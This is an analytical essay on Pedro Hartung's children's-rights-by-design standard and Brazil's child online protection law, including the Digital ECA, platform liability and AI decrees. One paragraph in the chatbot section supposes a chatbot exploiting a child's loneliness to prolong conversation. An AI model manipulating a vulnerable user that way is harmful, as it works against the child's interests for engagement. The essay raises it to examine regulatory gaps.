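Privacy law has often left decisions about children's data to their parents. In the United States, online services need a parent's consent before they collect data from a child under 13. Brazil's 2018 data protection law also calls for the specific consent of at least one parent. Hartung thinks such consent often creates only an "illusion of protection". Families may have no real alternative to a service, and they face too much information, too many requests and data processing that is too complex to follow. Most therefore agree to terms they don't fully understand.

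He also objects that consent moves responsibility from the company to the family. Suppose a game collects a child's location without needing it. Under a consent rule, the company can do this once a parent accepts a notice. Under Hartung's standard, it would first have to consider whether collecting the location is compatible with the child's rights. If it isn't, the company should leave the feature out, even if the parent has agreed. Consent can still play a part, but he doesn't accept it as the only test.

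In a later presentation to the Senate, Instituto Alana distinguished the data children share with other people from the data that institutions and companies hold about them. Parents and teachers can reduce the risks of sharing by talking to children and teaching them about media, but they can do much less about commercial profiling, predictions, attempts to shape behaviour, or automated decisions. The slides do not name the speaker.

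The slides also cite a 2024 survey of young Brazilian internet users. In it, 52% agreed that everyone finds the same information when searching online, and 45% agreed that the first post they see on social media is the latest one from their contacts. These answers suggest that many children don't know when an algorithm is selecting what they see. The slides give no figures for adults, who may have similar misconceptions.

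In 2023 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, also moved away from relying on consent. It said that companies could process children's data on any of the grounds in the data protection law, provided that the child's best interest prevailed. This fits Hartung's view that consent shouldn't decide everything, but it also means a company can sometimes process a child's data without asking a parent. Children's protection therefore depends largely on who judges their best interest and how strictly.

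### What the standard asks of companies

Hartung's recommendations go well beyond the privacy notice, covering how a company is run, how it develops products and how it provides them to users. Even an excellent notice doesn't prevent a company from paying its designers according to how long children stay on the app.

He also wants children everywhere to get the best protection a company already offers. His example is YouTube Kids, which reached Brazil more than a year after the United States.

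Brazilian children could use YouTube's main service throughout the delay. If YouTube thought American children needed a separate version, Brazilian children probably needed one just as much. The delay alone doesn't prove neglect, though, since a company may need time to translate a product and find suitable videos.

Developers have practical reasons for doing less than Hartung asks. Pothong and Livingstone (2025), in *Global developers’ insights into Child Rights by Design*, found that costs limit what developers can do, and that competing priorities make the full range of children's rights hard to accommodate, especially in low-income countries. The prospect of selling in highly regulated markets, above all Europe, could encourage them to pay more attention. That supports Hartung's complaint about unequal protection, but it also suggests that a voluntary standard will work best where the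 law already pushes companies in the same direction. (Sonia Livingstone directs the London research centre that Hartung advises, so the study comes from people who share his general aim.)

The standard would also give a company as much discretion over a child's best interest as judges already have, even though the company would have money at stake. A video service could claim that personalised recommendations help children learn, while a children's rights lawyer could call the same feature manipulative. Without specific rules or an outside check, the company's view would usually win.

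### Whether the Convention binds companies

The brief's subtitle refers to "the duties of tech companies" under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, and Hartung reads the Convention as binding companies as well as states. The usual view is that it binds only states, because only states can join it. Article 4 requires "States Parties" to put the rights into effect. Article 3, on the best interest of the child, mentions private bodies only in the phrase "public or private social welfare institutions", which does not cover social networks.

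There is no international procedure for enforcing the Convention against a company either. A child can complain to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child about a state that has accepted its complaints procedure, but not about a company such as Meta or Google.

The committee takes a position in between. In its 2013 comment on business, it recognised that companies in practice have responsibilities towards children, but said no legally binding international instrument yet covered companies' human rights responsibilities. In its 2021 comment on the digital environment, it asked states to regulate companies and ban the profiling of children for commercial purposes. Alana took part in discussions around the 2021 comment and produced an annotated Brazilian version with São Paulo prosecutors.

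Hartung's claim is therefore weak if it means that a child could sue a company under the Convention alone, but much stronger if it is about what states must make companies do. In Brazil he can also rely on Article 227. In a country without such an article, legislators would have to enact his standard, or companies would have to choose to follow it.

### Meta and "digital colonialism"

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would loosen content moderation and replace its partnership with fact-checkers with notes added by users. Brazil's Attorney General's office held a public hearing on the changes on 22 January. IRIS (2025), a Brazilian internet research institute that took part, pointed out that the switch to user notes applied only in the United States at the time.

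In an interview that week with Ferreira of Agência Brasil, Hartung regretted that the platforms had stayed away from the hearing. He thought the changes, even if they hadn't reached Brazil, signaled to the rest of the industry that the internet was a space without law. He expected more bullying, more hate speech and more images of violence against children, some of which abusers could use to threaten their victims.

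Some of his predictions were better founded than others. Meta had said it would keep searching automatically for the most serious violations, including child sexual exploitation, and would rely on user reports for less serious ones. Bullying was therefore more likely to go undetected than known abuse images. Hartung said that weak moderation was a fault of the whole industry and had made the internet a "minefield" for children even before Meta's changes.

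Ferreira asked whether decisions by foreign companies conflicted with the ECA. Hartung replied that one could call this "digital colonialism". He said the same companies applied protective rules less in Brazil than elsewhere, but he gave no comparison in the interview. He cited survey figures showing that 93% of Brazilian children and adolescents had used the internet, with 71% on WhatsApp, 66% on YouTube, 60% on Instagram and 50% on TikTok. He argued that families treat these services like a public square, although companies have designed them to hold children's attention and make money from it.

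"Colonialism" fits the complaint about unequal protection fairly well. It explains less about addictive design, since American children use much the same apps. The term is also limited because Brazil has authority over foreign services that operate there. Hartung suggested how Brazil should use that authority.

He said the government didn't need to wait for new laws. The Ministry of Justice could act through its consumer protection office, and the ANPD could investigate companies that collected children's data illegally. In 2024, according to Instituto Alana, the ANPD had already made TikTok improve its age checks and close the feed that people in Brazil could watch without an account.

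Hartung also pointed to Conanda's Resolution 245, which sets out companies' duties to children online. He said these duties were not new because the ECA already contained them, and he asked the government to set up a committee across ministries to carry out the national policy on children's rights. He defends Conanda's earlier resolution on advertising similarly. This defence answers any complaint from companies that Conanda has exceeded its powers only if the resolution adds no duties, and in that case a regulator gains little from it.

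He gave families a smaller role. He wanted them to check what children see, and schools to teach children to read digital media critically. He welcomed the new law restricting phones in schools as a "breather" for this work. But he thought no individual solution would be enough, and urged parents to campaign together for regulation. Because some platforms are larger than many states, he also wanted Brazil to work with other countries and the European Union towards international governance of the internet. He did not explain what an agreement would require or who would enforce it.

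### The free-expression objection

Rules on moderation can lead platforms to remove lawful speech, because a company that risks a fine for leaving a post up, but nothing for taking it down, has a reason to remove anything doubtful. When Ferreira asked Hartung whether the dispute was about freedom of expression, he answered that it wasn't only about opinions. He was talking about serious crimes, and said he had seen images of child sexual abuse circulating freely on platforms without active moderation.

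That is a good answer for abuse images, which no serious theory of free speech protects. It is less complete for the hate speech and "inappropriate" content he also mentioned, where people disagree about what counts and a company may remove too much.

Children's rights by design avoids part of this problem. A rule against tracking a child for advertising, or one that makes accounts private by default, doesn't require anyone to judge a post. Such rules can still restrict speech indirectly if they force every reader to prove their age.

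Members of Congress had the same argument over the bill that became the Digital ECA. In August 2025 the leader of the right-wing Liberal Party in the Chamber of Deputies said his party would oppose the bill at any sign of censorship. Alana says two changes helped win over opponents. One allowed only victims, their guardians, prosecutors and child protection organisations to report offensive content, and the other provided for the supervisory authority to be set up by law. The first change makes it harder for political campaigners to flood a platform with complaints, but a teacher who finds abusive material about a pupil would have to ask one of those permitted to report it.

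Another objection concerned privacy. *Nota Técnica PL 2628/2022* (2025), a technical note that the news outlet Agência Pública put online, supported the bill's general aim. But it warned that formal age checks, such as uploading an identity document, could make companies collect too much sensitive data about minors. It proposed estimating age instead for low-risk services. Hartung's standard runs into the same problem, because a company must know roughly who is a child to treat children differently. The law partly answers the objection by forbidding companies to use age-check data for advertising profiles, though a company can still lose or leak the data.

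### Platform liability and the Digital ECA

When Hartung spoke to Agência Brasil, the Supreme Court was considering Article 19 of Brazil's 2014 internet law. The article generally made a platform liable for a user's post only if it had ignored a court order to remove it. On 26 June 2025 the court held the article partly unconstitutional. Platforms can now be liable if they ignore a notice about unlawful content, although claims about damage to someone's honour still need a court order. For certain grave content, including serious crimes against children, platforms must act without waiting for a notice. They are liable if they systematically fail to do so, and a single missed post isn't enough.

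The Digital ECA regulates the services themselves. Senator Alessandro Vieira introduced the bill in 2022, and the Senate passed it in December 2024. It gained support in August 2025, when a video by the influencer Felca about the sexualisation of children online drew tens of millions of views. The Chamber approved an amended version on 20 August, and the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2628, de 2022* records that the Senate sent the final text for signature later that month.

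President Lula signed it on 17 September. According to the Senado Federal (2026), a decree issued the same day put the ANPD in charge of enforcement, and another law set 17 March 2026 as the date the new rules took effect.

The law has much in common with Hartung's 2020 brief. It requires protective settings by default and measures against compulsive use, and restricts loot boxes, the random rewards that players buy in games. Article 22 bans the use of profiling, emotional analysis and virtual reality to direct advertising at children. Article 26 forbids companies to build behavioural profiles of children for that purpose, even from group data, so a regulator doesn't have to decide whether a particular profile was good for a particular child. In his thesis, Hartung asked Congress to write specific rules of this kind.

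That doesn't show that the brief influenced the law. In Alana's account of the campaign, Isabella Henriques had a leading role. She wrote to the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, to ask for a meeting. Almost 30 civil society representatives attended it on 13 August, and Henriques spoke first, asking Motta to prioritize the existing bill over other proposals on the subject. Maria Mello spoke for Alana at a Senate hearing in May 2024 (Senado Federal transcript) and represented it at a hearing of Congress's communications council in 2026 (Senado Federal, 2026). Hartung's personal part in getting the law passed is undocumented.

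### Chatbots and the AI bill

Instituto Alana (2026) lists AI chatbots and internet-connected toys among the products the Digital ECA covers. Decree 12.880 requires generative AI providers to guard against manipulating children. The research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2026) points out that the decree also treats AI systems that allow sexually explicit interactions as pornographic content. Providers must hide or blur such content until they have verified the user's age, and can't simply ask users whether they are adults.

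The duty to prevent manipulation matters because the advertising rules leave a gap. A chatbot might remember that a child is lonely and use this to keep the conversation going. If the company sells no advertising, Article 26 doesn't apply. The decree could still cover the chatbot, but the ANPD would have to decide when a friendly reply becomes manipulation.

A presentation by Undime, the association of Brazil's municipal education heads, summarises two other decrees from 2026 that deal with online harm more widely. Decree 12.975 updates the internet law after the Supreme Court's ruling. Decree 12.976 gives platforms up to two hours to remove intimate images and bans "deep nudes", fake nude pictures made with AI.

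Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, grew out of a draft by the Senate commission that received Alana's submission in 2022. It sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses, including helping people create child sexual abuse material. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber. Emanuella Ribeiro spoke there for Alana in July 2025, and her slides begin with Article 227 and the special vulnerability of children. The bill's status in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

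Alana's other recent work on AI also comes from Hartung's colleagues or from the institute as a whole. Its lawyer João Coelho was an invited speaker at a Chamber hearing in November 2025 that touched on generative AI and children, according to the Câmara dos Deputados (2025). In July 2026 Alana reported three experiments on AI services for schools. The answers got worse as questions about Black or Indigenous culture became more specific, and some systems responded that the information didn't exist. Hartung made a related point about platforms in 2025, saying that the internet adds to the violence and discrimination that Black children, girls and children from poor outskirts already face.

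His own documented contribution to AI regulation is the UNICEF brief, which Moara Oliveira attached to the 2022 submission. AI doesn't come up in the Agência Brasil interview. Searches found no statements by him on AI from 2025 or 2026, whether on chatbots, automated decisions, or wider risks such as people losing control of advanced AI systems, though he may have made some.

His argument about consent applies easily to chatbots. A parent who can't follow how a social network uses data is unlikely to predict what a chatbot will tell a child over months of private conversation, so clicking "agree" does little to protect the child. The argument is less useful for systems that children never use, such as software that helps a city decide which families to investigate for neglect, because no one asks those parents for consent. Hartung's thesis is a better guide here than his brief, because in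 the thesis he argues that the State must justify its decision by the rights of the particular child.
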